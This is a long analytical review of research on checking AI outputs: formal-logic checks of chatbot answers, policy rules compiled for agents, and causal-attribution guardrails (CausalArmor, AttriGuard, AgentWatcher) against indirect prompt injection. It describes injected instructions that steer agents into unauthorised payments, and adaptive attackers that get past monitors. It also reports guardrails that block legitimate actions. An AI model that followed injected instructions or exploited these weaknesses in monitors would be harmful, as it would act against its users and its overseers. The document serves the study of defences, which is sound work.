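Only the AWS check and LINC reached the team's target of 99%. LINC made fewer wrong approvals but failed to translate 696 of the 1,689 items, while the AWS check failed on 5.

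Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals that the check made with one translation. It also removed 148 of the 317 correct approvals, or about nine for each wrong approval removed.

The judge model made three times as many wrong approvals as the AWS check, but it also approved more than twice as many right answers. Of the answers the AWS check approved, 5.6% were wrong, compared with 7.6% for the judge. This gap is small enough to be due to chance. Most of the difference in soundness comes from the AWS check approving fewer answers.

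Because items were run repeatedly, the 1,689 decisions are also weaker evidence than decisions on 1,689 different items would be. The 558 opportunities for a wrong approval came from 186 different items. The 10 mistakes involved between 4 and 10 of those items, or 2% to 5%.

### What the soundness score leaves out

A check that approves nothing has a soundness score of 100%, so the score is of little use without recall. The score also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If 99.5% of a chatbot's answers are right, a company could approve them all without checking and still score 99.5%.

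An and colleagues acknowledge that a check can improve its score by withholding approval, so they also report recall. They chose the score because AWS's customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one request is to get a wrong approval. They argue that a withheld approval is not a failure, because the system can revise the answer or send it to an employee.

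The cost of that approach depends on the number of answers involved. Suppose an airline's chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 9,500 are right, and the check performs as it did in the test:

| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (9,500) | about 1,420 | about 8,080 |
| Wrong answers (500) | about 9 | about 491 |

About 0.6% of the approved answers are wrong, compared with 5% of all answers, so employees could reasonably skip checking the approved ones. But that would reduce their workload by only 14%, leaving some 8,570 answers to check. About 94% of those would be right, so a lack of approval is very weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

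These rates may not carry over to a real airline. The wrong answers in the test were right answers altered mechanically, and An and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot's own mistakes may look different. A company's policy may also be easier or harder to translate than those tested, and vetting may improve the results.

A company could instead block only answers the check finds "invalid". The published comparison groups together every finding other than "valid", so it does not show how many wrong answers such a company would let through.

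These results also don't account for the "up to 99% accuracy" that AWS advertises. The soundness score measures something else, and in this test 42.4% of the check's decisions to approve or not were correct.

### Revising answers with the check's feedback

To test their proposal on human-vetted policies from six businesses, An and colleagues gave a language model the check's findings and had it rewrite each answer that the check did not approve. After three rounds, the share of approved answers rose from 9% to 46%. Most of the gain came from "satisfiable" answers, for which the feedback includes the two contrasting scenarios.

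The same check scored the revised answers, so the rise does not show how many were right or useful. In the park example, the chatbot could change its answer to "$35.40 is not enough if you don't buy credits", which follows from the rules but still doesn't tell the customer how to get in.

Feedback helped less on the main benchmark, where nobody had vetted the policies. Approvals rose from 10.5% to 19.2% after three rounds and 23.6% after ten. The team also checked the final answers with other methods. The published scores imply that the judge model rejected about four in ten of the answers the AWS check approved, and FACTS Grounding about a quarter. Both methods had rejected at least that share of correct answers in the main test, so these rejections are weak evidence of mistakes.

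The results were clearer for the 14 questions that the documents could not answer. After revision, the AWS check approved an answer to one of them. The judge model approved answers to 9, and the other methods approved answers to all 14.

Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, because three language models have to translate the exchange. An answer revised three times needs four checks, and the checks alone take 20 to 60 seconds. That would be a long wait in a live chat but might be acceptable for email.

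### An airline policy before and after vetting

To see how much vetting helps, An and colleagues compared two formal versions of Ryanair's refund policy. They left the first as the software produced it, and people spent several hours correcting the second. The 62 test items came from the policy's wording, a language model and three people. The team decided by hand which answers were right.

| | Before vetting | After vetting |
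|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved (of 44) | 11 (25.0%) | 20 (45.5%) |
| Wrong approvals (of 18) | 2 (11.1%) | 0 |
| Soundness score | 96.8% | 100% |

The paper prints a wrong-approval rate of 8.7% before vetting, but its own counts, 2 out of 18, give 11.1%.

The vetting resolved problems that would matter to customers. The policy begins with a general statement that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated are not entitled to a refund, and lists exceptions much later. The software turned that statement into a rule without exceptions. Given a test answer that a passenger denied boarding by the airline could get a refund, the check returned "impossible" and identified the two conflicting rules. Staff could then add the exception.

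Other problems were in the policy itself. Passengers may be entitled to a refund if their flight is delayed by at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this applies to people who travelled anyway. The policy also covers only a death before the day of travel, not one on the day. Someone at the airline has to decide what such rules mean.

The perfect soundness score after vetting rests on 18 wrong answers. By the formula for tests without failures, the upper limit on the wrong-approval rate is

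1 − 0.05^(1/18) ≈ 15%

Even this upper limit is generous, because people ran some of the tests while correcting the policy and held back only about a third. If that third contained six of the wrong answers, the upper limit from fresh cases alone would be about 39%. The fall from two wrong approvals to none could also be chance. The evidence that recall improved is stronger, though more than half of the right answers were still not approved.

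Several hours of work on one refund policy is manageable, but larger documents are harder to vet. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. An and colleagues note that reading every rule gives strong assurance but becomes difficult when many complex rules interact.

No independent test appears to have measured the product's error rates. In *The cure?* (2025), the consultancy tecRacer calls the product "complicated". *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes the loss of recall in the AWS experiments as a significant pitfall. AWS has not released its altered version of ConditionalQA, so outsiders cannot repeat the main test exactly, but they could run the product on their own questions and answers.

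### Whether the formula means what the rule means

A solver's proof is reliable only if the formula it receives correctly translates the original text. Comparing several translations helps catch errors only if they don't all make the same mistake.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested a way to find such mistakes without a correct formula to compare against. A language model translates a rule into logic, the resulting formula back into English, and that English into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, at least one translation changed the meaning.

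They tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. On the first attempt, the two formulas were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. The team then had a model identify the step that had gone wrong and repair it. In the best arrangement, this raised that share to 91% for traffic rules and 95% for wildlife rules.

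Agreement doesn't guarantee that either formula is right. Suppose a policy allows a refund "if the flight was cancelled and the airline offered no alternative". If the first translation drops the second condition, the English version will probably leave it out too, and so will the second formula. The formulas then match, and both allow refunds that the policy does not.

To look for errors of this kind, Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate model to compare each original rule with the English version of its formula. The model flagged possible changes in meaning in about 16% of the rules that had passed the equivalence test and 29% of those that had failed. This comparison is unreliable on legal text, so the 16% is not a measured error rate, but the equivalence test does seem to be somewhat informative. The rules that resisted repair often had exceptions, nested conditions or thresholds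 that depended on something else, all of which are common in refund policies.

Choosing the most common translation can also be unsafe. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) gives the example of an AWS cloud security rule that requires all methods in a certain service to have logging enabled. A language model produced ten formulas for this rule. Four required every existing method to have logging, a condition that a service with no methods satisfies automatically. Three others also required at least one method to exist. These three were right because AWS treats a service without logging as a violation, but a majority vote would choose the four.

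Acar and Goldweber instead order the candidate formulas from strictest to loosest. Starting from the strictest, a language model judges whether the extra cases that the next formula would allow still satisfy the rule, and the search stops when the answer is no. If the model wrongly answers no, the company gets a rule that is stricter than necessary, but violations get through only if it wrongly answers yes.

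They tested this method on 64 security rules. For 44 of them, all the candidate formulas were equivalent, so it didn't matter which one was chosen. For the other 20, majority voting chose a formula that allowed violations 5 times, and the new method never did. With only 20 cases, the new method's true failure rate could be as high as 14%. In a larger test of 152 rules, it made at least 3 unsafe choices. It may have made more, because people inspected only the cases a language model had flagged.

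AWS's product normally requires all three translations to agree, so this isn't a test of the product. The accuracy figures also cover only the 20 rules on which the candidates disagreed, so they don't show how often unanimous translations are wrong, which is what an auditor of the product would most want to know.

A wrong translation may also produce the right verdict on the cases tested. If a formula omits the condition about alternative flights, for example, the error will not show up until someone tests a case in which the customer was offered one. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes research by Singh and colleagues on a tool for detecting such mistranslations.

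A language model can introduce a further error when it tells the user the solver's result. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) found that when the input contained no misleading text, four of five small open models always restated the verdict correctly and the fifth reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. Misleading text made reversals much more common, so they recommend that the software, rather than the model, print the verdict.

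### Compiling policies into rules for agents

Checking an agent's actions avoids translating each answer, but someone still has to translate the company's policy into rules. Several research groups are trying to automate the policy translation.

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes rules in Cedar, the language AWS uses in its agent gateway. The system first turns each requirement into a small condition for a person or a model to approve. It then uses these conditions to calculate which requests the rules must allow and which they must deny. A language model writes the rules, and a solver compares them with that target and returns any request that the rules handle wrongly.

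The team tested AUTOCEDAR on 200 cases for which they had separately produced a correct set of rules. AUTOCEDAR's rules allowed exactly the right requests in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same language model wrote the rules directly. Three runs did not finish. In the remaining 19, the rules passed all of AUTOCEDAR's own checks but were wrong because the target was wrong. In 17 of these, the target required the rules to allow requests that they should have denied.

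One of the paper's examples shows how such a mistake can happen. A musician wants to let her band download her new album. If the system records only that a user has the role "band member", members of any band can download it. The rules need to record which band made the album and who belongs to that band. Later checks would not detect the problem because they all use the same vocabulary.

People may not detect it either. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025), an earlier study involving two of AUTOCEDAR's developers, tested how well people review changes to access rules. On the hardest part of the task, reviewers were right 39% of the time, rising to 93% with a tool that summarised which requests the rules allowed. A company that relies on human vetting should therefore find out how accurate its reviewers are and what information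 they need.

Strict rules can also stop useful work. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records into code. An earlier team had written controls for 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded agent runs to see which ones the translated rules would block.

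The rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to write to a record on ordinary tasks, and all such runs on tasks designed to manipulate the agent into breaking the policy. Many of the ordinary runs may have broken the policy, which requires, for instance, that agents get confirmation before writing. But a system that blocked every attempt to write would score 100% on both sets. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy their rules cover, but not whether agents could still do their jobs. They warn that developers may switch off controls that are too restrictive.

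*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) turns written policies into code that checks an agent's actions and reports any violation to the agent so that it can try again. A mid-sized open model successfully completed simulated telecom support tasks 32% of the time without these checks and 42% of the time with them.

The larger gain came from rules that the policy did not contain. The team studied some failed runs and found, for example, that the tasks required agents to add exactly 2 gigabytes of data, but the policy said at most 2. Adding checks for such unwritten requirements raised success to 71%. It reached 88% when the team also checked that the agent had taken every action the customer's request called for. These rules came partly from failures on the benchmark, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks.

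Bhat and colleagues also produced a version of the checks with computer-checked proofs that the code matches a formal specification. This version succeeded on 84% of the tasks, compared with 88% for code that people had validated. With the proofs, people have to review only the specification instead of the whole program, but the proofs can't make up for a requirement missing from the specification.

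In a general safety test, the checks raised the agents' safety score from 49% to 58%. But because the checks applied vague policies cautiously, the agents became less helpful on some tasks that they could have completed safely. One policy, for example, was to avoid using tools before obtaining the necessary information, but it didn't specify what that information was.

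## Tests of causal attribution in agent guardrails

Rules on an agent's actions, including policies compiled into access rules, determine which requests it may make. They may not distinguish a payment the user wants from one caused by indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the agent reads), because both can be permitted requests to the same tool. Some guardrails therefore use causal attribution. Before an agent takes a consequential action, such as sending money, they estimate how much the user's request and any outside material each contribute to it. If the outside material is the main influence, they treat the action as a possible attack.

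Developers report that these guardrails stop nearly all standard attacks. However, a user can want an action that depends heavily on outside material. *Influence Is Not Authority*, an August 2026 audit by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, found that the measure behind one of these guardrails reacts strongly to such actions even when they are legitimate.

### Leave-one-out attribution

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure influence by removing one part of the input at a time. The influence of a part X on a proposed action is

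influence of X = log P(action, given everything) − log P(action, given everything except X)

where P is the probability that a language model gives to the action, and log is the natural logarithm. If removing X makes the action much less likely, X has a high score. If removing it makes no difference, X scores zero.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, but a document the agent has read leads it to propose paying a stranger called Mallory instead. The probability that it proposes this payment is 0.80 with its full context, 0.60 without the user's request and 0.02 without the document (the figures are invented). The request scores log(0.80/0.60) = 0.29 and the document scores log(0.80/0.02) = 3.69, so the document is the main cause of the proposed payment.

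Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this method is not a full structural causal model. It can miss overlapping influences. If either of two documents would be enough to produce the action, removing just one changes little, so both get low scores. The researchers found in their tests that even multi-turn attacks usually depended on one decisive passage, but they do not rule out an attacker who spreads the influence across more passages.

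### How CausalArmor uses the scores

CausalArmor checks only privileged actions, such as sending, writing or executing something, and only when the agent has read outside material. It works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a privileged action.
2. A smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, calculates the action's probability with everything present, without the user's request, and without each tool result in turn. Many commercial models do not supply these probabilities, so CausalArmor uses the smaller model as a stand-in. It divides each score by the length of the action so that long requests don't get higher scores.
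3. CausalArmor flags any tool result whose score is higher than the request's score minus a margin, τ. By default τ is zero, so a result is suspect if it has more influence than the user. Raising τ flags more results.
4. A language model rewrites the flagged results. Its instructions are to remove commands and keep facts that are relevant to the user's request.
5. CausalArmor blanks out the reasoning that the agent wrote after the first flagged result, because the agent may already have accepted the attacker's instruction.
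6. The agent chooses again, and the system carries out the new choice without scoring it.

A flag therefore leads to cleaning, and the agent can still go on to make the payment.

Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor against three kinds of attack on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The attack success rate here is the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wants.

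| Model running the agent | Tasks completed when not attacked, without → with CausalArmor | Attack success, without → with CausalArmor | Time per task when not attacked, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.6% → 56.3% | 7.1–32.5% → 0.4–0.6% | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.4% → 82.5% | 2.3–19.0% → 0–0.5% | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8% → 86.6% | 5.1–8.9% → 0–0.1% | 1.22 |

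The paper describes the effect on ordinary work as small, but the two stronger models completed six or seven percentage points fewer tasks. PromptArmor, a defence that cleans every tool result, stopped attacks about as well. Agents using it took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long as agents with no defence and completed between 41% and 77% of tasks. In this comparison, attribution helped by reducing unnecessary cleaning and had little effect on how many attacks got through.

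A harder test used DoomArena, in which an attacking language model reads the conversation and alters a shop's product catalogue. On 115 retail tasks with Gemini 3 Pro, each run with five random seeds, CausalArmor cut attack success from 88.87% to 3.65%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 71.0% of tasks with CausalArmor and 73.6% with no defence. PIGuard, which does not use attribution, cut attack success to 5.57% but also cut task completion without an attack to 55.1%. Almost no tasks succeeded under attack with any defence. Even when a defence stopped the attack, the attacker could have deleted information the agent needed to help the customer.

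### The bound on attack success

Kim and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds:

P(attack succeeds) ≤ T × M × e^−(β + γ)

T is the number of steps the agent takes and M is the number of malicious actions available to it. The other two terms come from assumptions about the model and the cleaning:

- **The model is capable.** If one removes the cleaned material entirely, the model prefers the user's intended action to every malicious one, by at least β in log-probability.
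- **The cleaning works.** The cleaned material supports the intended action more than any malicious one, by at least γ.

The two gaps add up, so the intended action is at least e^(β + γ) times as likely as any particular malicious action. Since no probability exceeds 1, each malicious action has a probability of at most e^−(β + γ). Summing over M actions and T steps gives the bound.

The limit's usefulness depends on the size of the gaps. For an agent with 10 steps and 5 malicious actions, the limit is about 0.2% if β + γ is 10. If β + γ is 3, the formula gives 2.5, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The number of malicious actions can also be large. The paper counts tools, but a single payment tool can pay many wrong accounts.

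Nobody has measured β and γ for every malicious action. Kim and colleagues support the first assumption by citing the high share of tasks that agents complete when not under attack. They support the second by showing that flagged material loses most of its influence after cleaning, but acknowledge that this doesn't estimate γ for each malicious action.

The second assumption also requires the attribution check to have caught the attack. If the check misses the attack, there is no cleaned material to support either action, so γ cannot be above zero. The bound therefore applies to an agent whose outside material has been cleaned effectively, and it does not limit how often the check misses an attack.

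### AttriGuard's replay

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that has the agent's own model make its decision again after a second language model has rewritten the outside material in a weaker form. The method doesn't use probabilities. The rewriting turns structured data into ordinary sentences and commands into neutral descriptions. For example, an instruction to send a report becomes a statement that the text calls for sending it. The replay keeps the agent's earlier actions the same, so differences in the decision come mainly from the rewriting.

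AttriGuard then compares the proposed action with the replay:

1. If the replay does not use the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the action.
2. If the tool and all the details match, the action goes ahead.
3. If the tool matches but the details differ, a language model judges whether the action is consistent with the user's task.

The rewritten material is used only for this comparison. When He and colleagues had an agent work directly from it, the agent completed 62% of tasks, compared with 71% under the normal arrangement, probably because rewriting loses details the agent needs.

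On AgentDojo, AttriGuard cut the success rate of four fixed attacks to 0% with both models in the main comparison. Without it, the most effective attack succeeded 33% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 22% on Llama 3.3 70B. Gemini completed more ordinary tasks with the defence than without it, while Llama's completion rate fell from 60% to 54%. Llama's drop was roughly 20% on travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool requests. Average running time roughly tripled, from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds with Llama.

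Fixed attacks are a weak test because a real attacker can adjust to the defence. He and colleagues gave an automated attacker full knowledge of each defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. It beat AttriGuard in 4 cases (6.6%) with Gemini and 6 (9.8%) with Llama. With Gemini, it beat PromptArmor in 30% of cases and another defence, MELON, in 82%, although both had stopped every fixed attack in the same cases. CausalArmor's 3.65% is not comparable with these figures because the DoomArena attacker adapted to the conversation but lacked this knowledge of the defence.

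All the successful attacks on AttriGuard were meant to make the agent visit a particular website. Visiting a website can be a reasonable step in many tasks, so the replay often included that step too.

The tests also left out cases in which the user lets outside material decide what the agent does, such as "Complete the to-do list in this file". Replaying the agent's decision cannot show whether an item on the list is genuine. Businesses that use agents to work through invoices or support tickets would often meet this problem. Excluding these cases, along with attacks that affect only the agent's text, removed 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases.

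### AgentWatcher's reading of influential passages

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) combines attribution with a language model that acts as a monitor. It selects passages using attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that govern how much it draws on each piece of text. The monitor then reads the selected passages, the user's task and the proposed action, and applies written rules about what counts as an injection. A high attention weight does not establish that removing the passage would change the action, so it is weaker evidence of cause than a leave-one-out score.

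On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher cut attack success from 22% to at most 1%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%. Each check took about 8 seconds. But attack success was just as low when the monitor was given all the material without attribution, and the agent still completed 70% of tasks. Nearly all the protection on this benchmark therefore came from the monitor. Attribution helped more with some long documents. In a code-completion test, for example, it reduced the success of one attack from 10% to 3%.

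### When a legitimate action looks like an attack

In an ordinary test, attacked and normal cases differ in the outside text, the proposed action and the user's permission all at once, so a good detection rate doesn't show which of these the guardrail responds to. Ahad and colleagues separated these three factors.

The test set has 24 cases, six each for sending money, sending email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to a Slack workspace. Each case has two versions in which the user authorises the same action and the agent proposes it with identical details. In one, the user's request includes a value the action needs, such as an account number. In the other, a legitimate tool supplies that value. A further version changes the action to one the user has not authorised, such as paying someone else.

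Suppose the user asks the agent to pay Alice, and the agent finds her account number with a banking tool. With everything present, the probability of the payment is 0.80. Without the request it falls to 0.10, because the agent has little reason to pay anyone. Without the lookup it falls to 0.02, because the agent would have to guess the number. The scores are

request: log(0.80/0.10) = 2.08
lookup: log(0.80/0.02) = 3.69

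The lookup has more influence, so CausalArmor's default rule flags a payment that the user asked for. The table compares this with two other payments. All the figures are invented:

| Payment | Without the request | Without the tool result | Request's score | Tool result's score | Request minus tool result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, number in the request | 0.01 | 0.70 | 4.38 | 0.13 | 4.25 |
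| Alice, number from the lookup | 0.10 | 0.02 | 2.08 | 3.69 | −1.61 |
| Mallory, because of text in the tool result | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 3.69 | −3.40 |

A lower figure in the last column means the payment looks more like an attack. The payment to Mallory correctly has the lowest figure. But moving Alice's number from the request to the lookup lowers the figure by 5.86, while changing the recipient to Mallory lowers it by only another 1.79.

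The real cases followed this pattern on average. Ahad and colleagues scored them with Llama 3.3 70B and with Gemma 3 12B, which CausalArmor uses. With both models, moving the value to a tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, by an average of 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. Unauthorised actions scored lower still, but only by an average of 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma.

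The pattern was less consistent in individual cases. The harmless change had the larger effect in 23 of 24 cases with Llama but in only 14 with Gemma. With Llama, the unauthorised action looked worse than the authorised one in 17 of the 24 cases.

No threshold cleanly separated authorised from unauthorised actions, which matters more to a company than the size of these shifts. At CausalArmor's default threshold, Gemma flagged 44 of 48 unauthorised actions, but also 35 of 48 authorised ones. When Ahad and colleagues set the threshold so that it flagged no authorised actions, Gemma missed 62.5% of the unauthorised actions and Llama missed 75%.

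These cases are artificial, but the same situation occurs in ordinary benchmark tasks. Among 29 legitimate privileged decisions, the user's request was the main influence in 75% of those where the user had supplied the needed value, and in 17% of those where the agent had to look it up. Kim and colleagues had described the user's request as the main influence on legitimate actions in general.

### From a score to a decision

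The audit also tested complete guardrails on authorised and unauthorised actions. AgentWatcher did well when the outside text agreed with the user, flagging 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and 4 of 24 authorised ones. When the outside text contained a conflicting instruction, it flagged all 24 actions of each kind, probably because the monitor is instructed to report any injection it finds, even if the proposed action correctly serves the user. It was detecting an attack in the text, whether or not the attack had affected the action.

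In a separate comparison on 200 inputs, AgentWatcher cut attack success from 16% to 0% but also cut completed tasks from 60% to 28%. Its developers reported a much smaller loss, but they measured it on tasks without attacks. In the version the audit tested, a flag cancels the pending action and deletes earlier tool results, so an agent under attack may lose information it needs to finish the task.

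For AttriGuard, Ahad and colleagues ran 240 checks on each kind of action:

| | Authorised actions (240) | Unauthorised actions (240) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the replay exactly and went ahead | 70 | 138 |
| Went to the judge | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the judge | 112 (66% of those judged) | 86 (85% of those judged) |
| Blocked in total | 113 (47.1%) | 87 (36.3%) |

The judge was stricter with unauthorised actions, but fewer of them reached it. In more than half of the checks, the replay reproduced the unauthorised action exactly, so the action went ahead without review. The audit does not establish whether this happened because the conflicting text survived the weakening.

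AttriGuard blocked a smaller share of the unauthorised actions, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 36.3 percentage points lower to 14.6 higher. The interval is wide because the 240 checks are repetitions of 24 cases. The data therefore don't show that AttriGuard blocks authorised actions more often, and they give no evidence that it blocks unauthorised ones more often.

### What happened in live runs

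AttriGuard did better when agents carried out whole tasks. Ahad and colleagues ran 14 tasks five times each, with and without the guardrail, under three kinds of outside text. Each figure below is out of 70 runs:

| Outside text | Unauthorised outcome, without → with AttriGuard | Authorised outcome achieved, without → with AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 0 → 0 | 41 → 35 |
| Agrees with the user | 0 → 0 | 60 → 52 |
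| Conflicts with the user | 17 → 2 | 38 → 47 |

Under conflicting text, AttriGuard reduced unauthorised outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9%. The interval for this reduction, 4 to 43 points, excludes zero, but the rise in authorised outcomes could be due to chance. Ahad and colleagues had predicted that users would lose more of their authorised outcomes to AttriGuard under conflicting text than under text that agreed with them, but found the opposite.

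In each of the 240 checks of AttriGuard, the researchers supplied an unauthorised action. In the live runs, the agent chose its own actions and could continue after a block. In the live runs with conflicting text, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised proposals, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also blocked 9 authorised proposals, and none of those runs achieved the authorised outcome.

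The live runs also exposed a fault in the version tested. After blocking an action, the guardrail sometimes let the next group of actions run without the usual check. This affected 18 of 168 privileged actions, two of which produced the unauthorised outcome. Only two protected runs ended in that outcome, so the fault may account for both. A local patch restored the check.

In 13 of the 420 runs, the benchmark marked the task as complete although the agent had not achieved the outcome the user authorised, so counting completed tasks would have hidden these failures.

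### What would reconcile the results

The audit is small, and its evidence about CausalArmor is indirect. It covers 24 constructed cases and 14 live tasks, and the live runs used one fixed conflicting instruction rather than an adaptive attacker. The CausalArmor code was not available, so Ahad and colleagues rebuilt the scoring method from the paper. When they ran their reconstruction as a complete system with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 3.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with the 0.4% to 0.6% that Kim and colleagues report for that model. The audit is good evidence that leave-one-out scores change with the source of information, but it does not establish how often the original CausalArmor would disrupt legitimate work.

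The cleaning step could explain why agents still complete most tasks even though the guardrail flags so many legitimate actions. In the reconstruction, 18 of 26 legitimate decisions triggered cleaning, which took about 2.4 seconds on average. If the cleaner removes commands but keeps Alice's account number, the agent can propose the same payment again and the user notices only a short delay. If it removes or alters the number, the payment fails. Researchers could find out which happens more often by running the original CausalArmor on the audit's cases and counting how many payments to Alice and to Mallory go through after cleaning.

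Benchmarks would also need to vary permission and source separately. Each task would have authorised and unauthorised versions, with the needed value coming from the user in some and from a tool in others. The tests would include attackers who know the defence, and testers would follow each run to its final effect.

A guardrail could also use influence to flag actions for closer review, and decide separately whether to permit them. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) partly follows this approach. At each step, the system predicts which tools the agent is likely to use next. If the agent chooses an unexpected tool, the system looks for outside text that favours that tool over the expected one. It separately traces values such as addresses back to their source. A language model then judges whether the text is malicious before the system removes anything. In the example, the payment tool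 would be expected, and the lookup of Alice's number would go to the judge as evidence. *ActGuard* reports low attack success with little loss of completed tasks, but it was not tested on the audit's matched cases.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies need to both filter text and limit an agent's authority, because filtering alone doesn't address the cause of the problem, and limiting authority without considering untrusted influence addresses only part of it. Recording authority is also difficult. *APEX* (2026) points out that a label showing where information came from has to stay attached when the model summarizes or rephrases that information, and that a system may have to infer who has authority over each detail of a request.

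For the payment to Alice, the user decides who receives the money and the bank's records supply the account number. Ordinary code could check that the number in the payment matches the record under Alice's name. That would stop a payment to Mallory's account, unless someone had already changed the record. He and colleagues acknowledge that attribution cannot verify whether material the user has chosen to rely on is authentic, so the bank would have to protect the record from tampering.

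## Tests of causal reasoning in language models and business tools

The guardrails in the previous section estimate what caused an agent's action. Companies also ask language models about causes in the business, such as whether a more generous refund policy would bring customers back. To answer well, a model may have to work out which factors affect which, estimate the size of an effect, and identify questions the evidence can't answer. Researchers have tested each of these abilities, and one vendor has tested whether agents do better with a causal model supplied by its software.

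### Questions that come with a causal graph

CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023, became one of the most common tests. It consists of automatically generated short stories that state which variables affect which and usually give some probabilities. Each story ends with a yes-or-no question about a correlation, an intervention or a counterfactual. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) tested several generations of models on 9,866 newly generated questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 55.5%, barely above chance, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5% with reasoning switched on.

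These scores are weak evidence of causal reasoning because many of the questions have shortcuts. One common type gives the chance of an outcome with and without a treatment, then asks whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. Comparing the first two numbers gives the right answer nearly every time, whatever the causal graph. In another type, the answer depends only on whether the question asks if one thing affects another or if it doesn't. Clarke and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features such as the question's length, certain words and the first few numbers, and it scored 87%.

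Clarke and colleagues also deleted the causal graph and background conditions from the questions, which lowered the scores of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they instead deleted some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. They conclude that the models probably learned the generator's patterns from public copies of its questions. Another possible explanation is that the models calculate properly when they have the graph and guess well when they don't. CLadder results aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

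The same researchers found that every commercial model they tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, a newer test of counterfactual questions where chance is 50%. But their simple classifier, trained only on CLadder, scored 79%. CounterBench therefore also seems to have surface patterns that make it possible to answer questions correctly without causal reasoning.

### Discovering the graph

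Business questions rarely come with a causal graph, so someone has to supply one. In *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked six models which of eight medical variables directly cause which others. GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect, but most models listed too many links. Several included a direct link from smoking to breathlessness, for example, although the correct graph has lung disease in between.

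The graph was the Asia network, a textbook example that models may remember. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that the small model gpt-5-nano was almost entirely right when asked to list the network's links from memory, but got 2 of 15 links for another network. The descriptions of the variables also matter. In the tests by Patel and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.29 out of 1 when it saw only the variables' names and 0.84 when the descriptions included hints about the structure.

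Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, addressed the memory problem by testing models on graphs that scientists had published after the models' training data ended. A method that used only a language model had an F1 score of 0.93 on the Asia network but 0.54 on a new 11-variable graph of Alzheimer's disease. These were older models, but the gap shows how much a familiar benchmark can inflate a model's score.

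### Should a language model decide what causes what?

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* that a language model should never determine whether a causal link exists or which way it runs. Their first argument is that language models learn correlations between words instead of causal structure, because they predict each word from all the words before it. Suppose rain makes the ground wet, and the wet ground makes people walk carefully. Once we know the ground is wet, knowing that it rained doesn't help us predict how people walk, but a language model takes the rain into account anyway.

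This argument shows that training on text does not guarantee causal knowledge, but it doesn't show that a model can't acquire any. A model that takes the rain into account can still learn that the rain makes no difference, because word-by-word prediction can represent any pattern of dependence.

Wu and colleagues also criticize combining language models with statistical discovery algorithms. Many of these algorithms score each candidate graph by how well it fits the data, and some researchers add a bonus for links that a language model suggests. The fit score depends on the number of records but the bonus doesn't, so the weight given to the model's suggestions depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The bonus can also invalidate the algorithm's mathematical guarantees. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 ordinary background text from sources such as Wikipedia, most of its wrong suggestions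 remained after this process. They attribute many published successes to prompts that already contained the answer.

Under their proposal, a model may suggest where to start the search for a graph, which changes to try and how to remove loops, but a statistical test or score chooses the final graph. That division is hard to maintain. In their own method, the model first rules out pairs of variables that it rates as very unlikely to be linked. If the search cannot restore such a pair, the model's rating has in effect excluded that link from the final graph.

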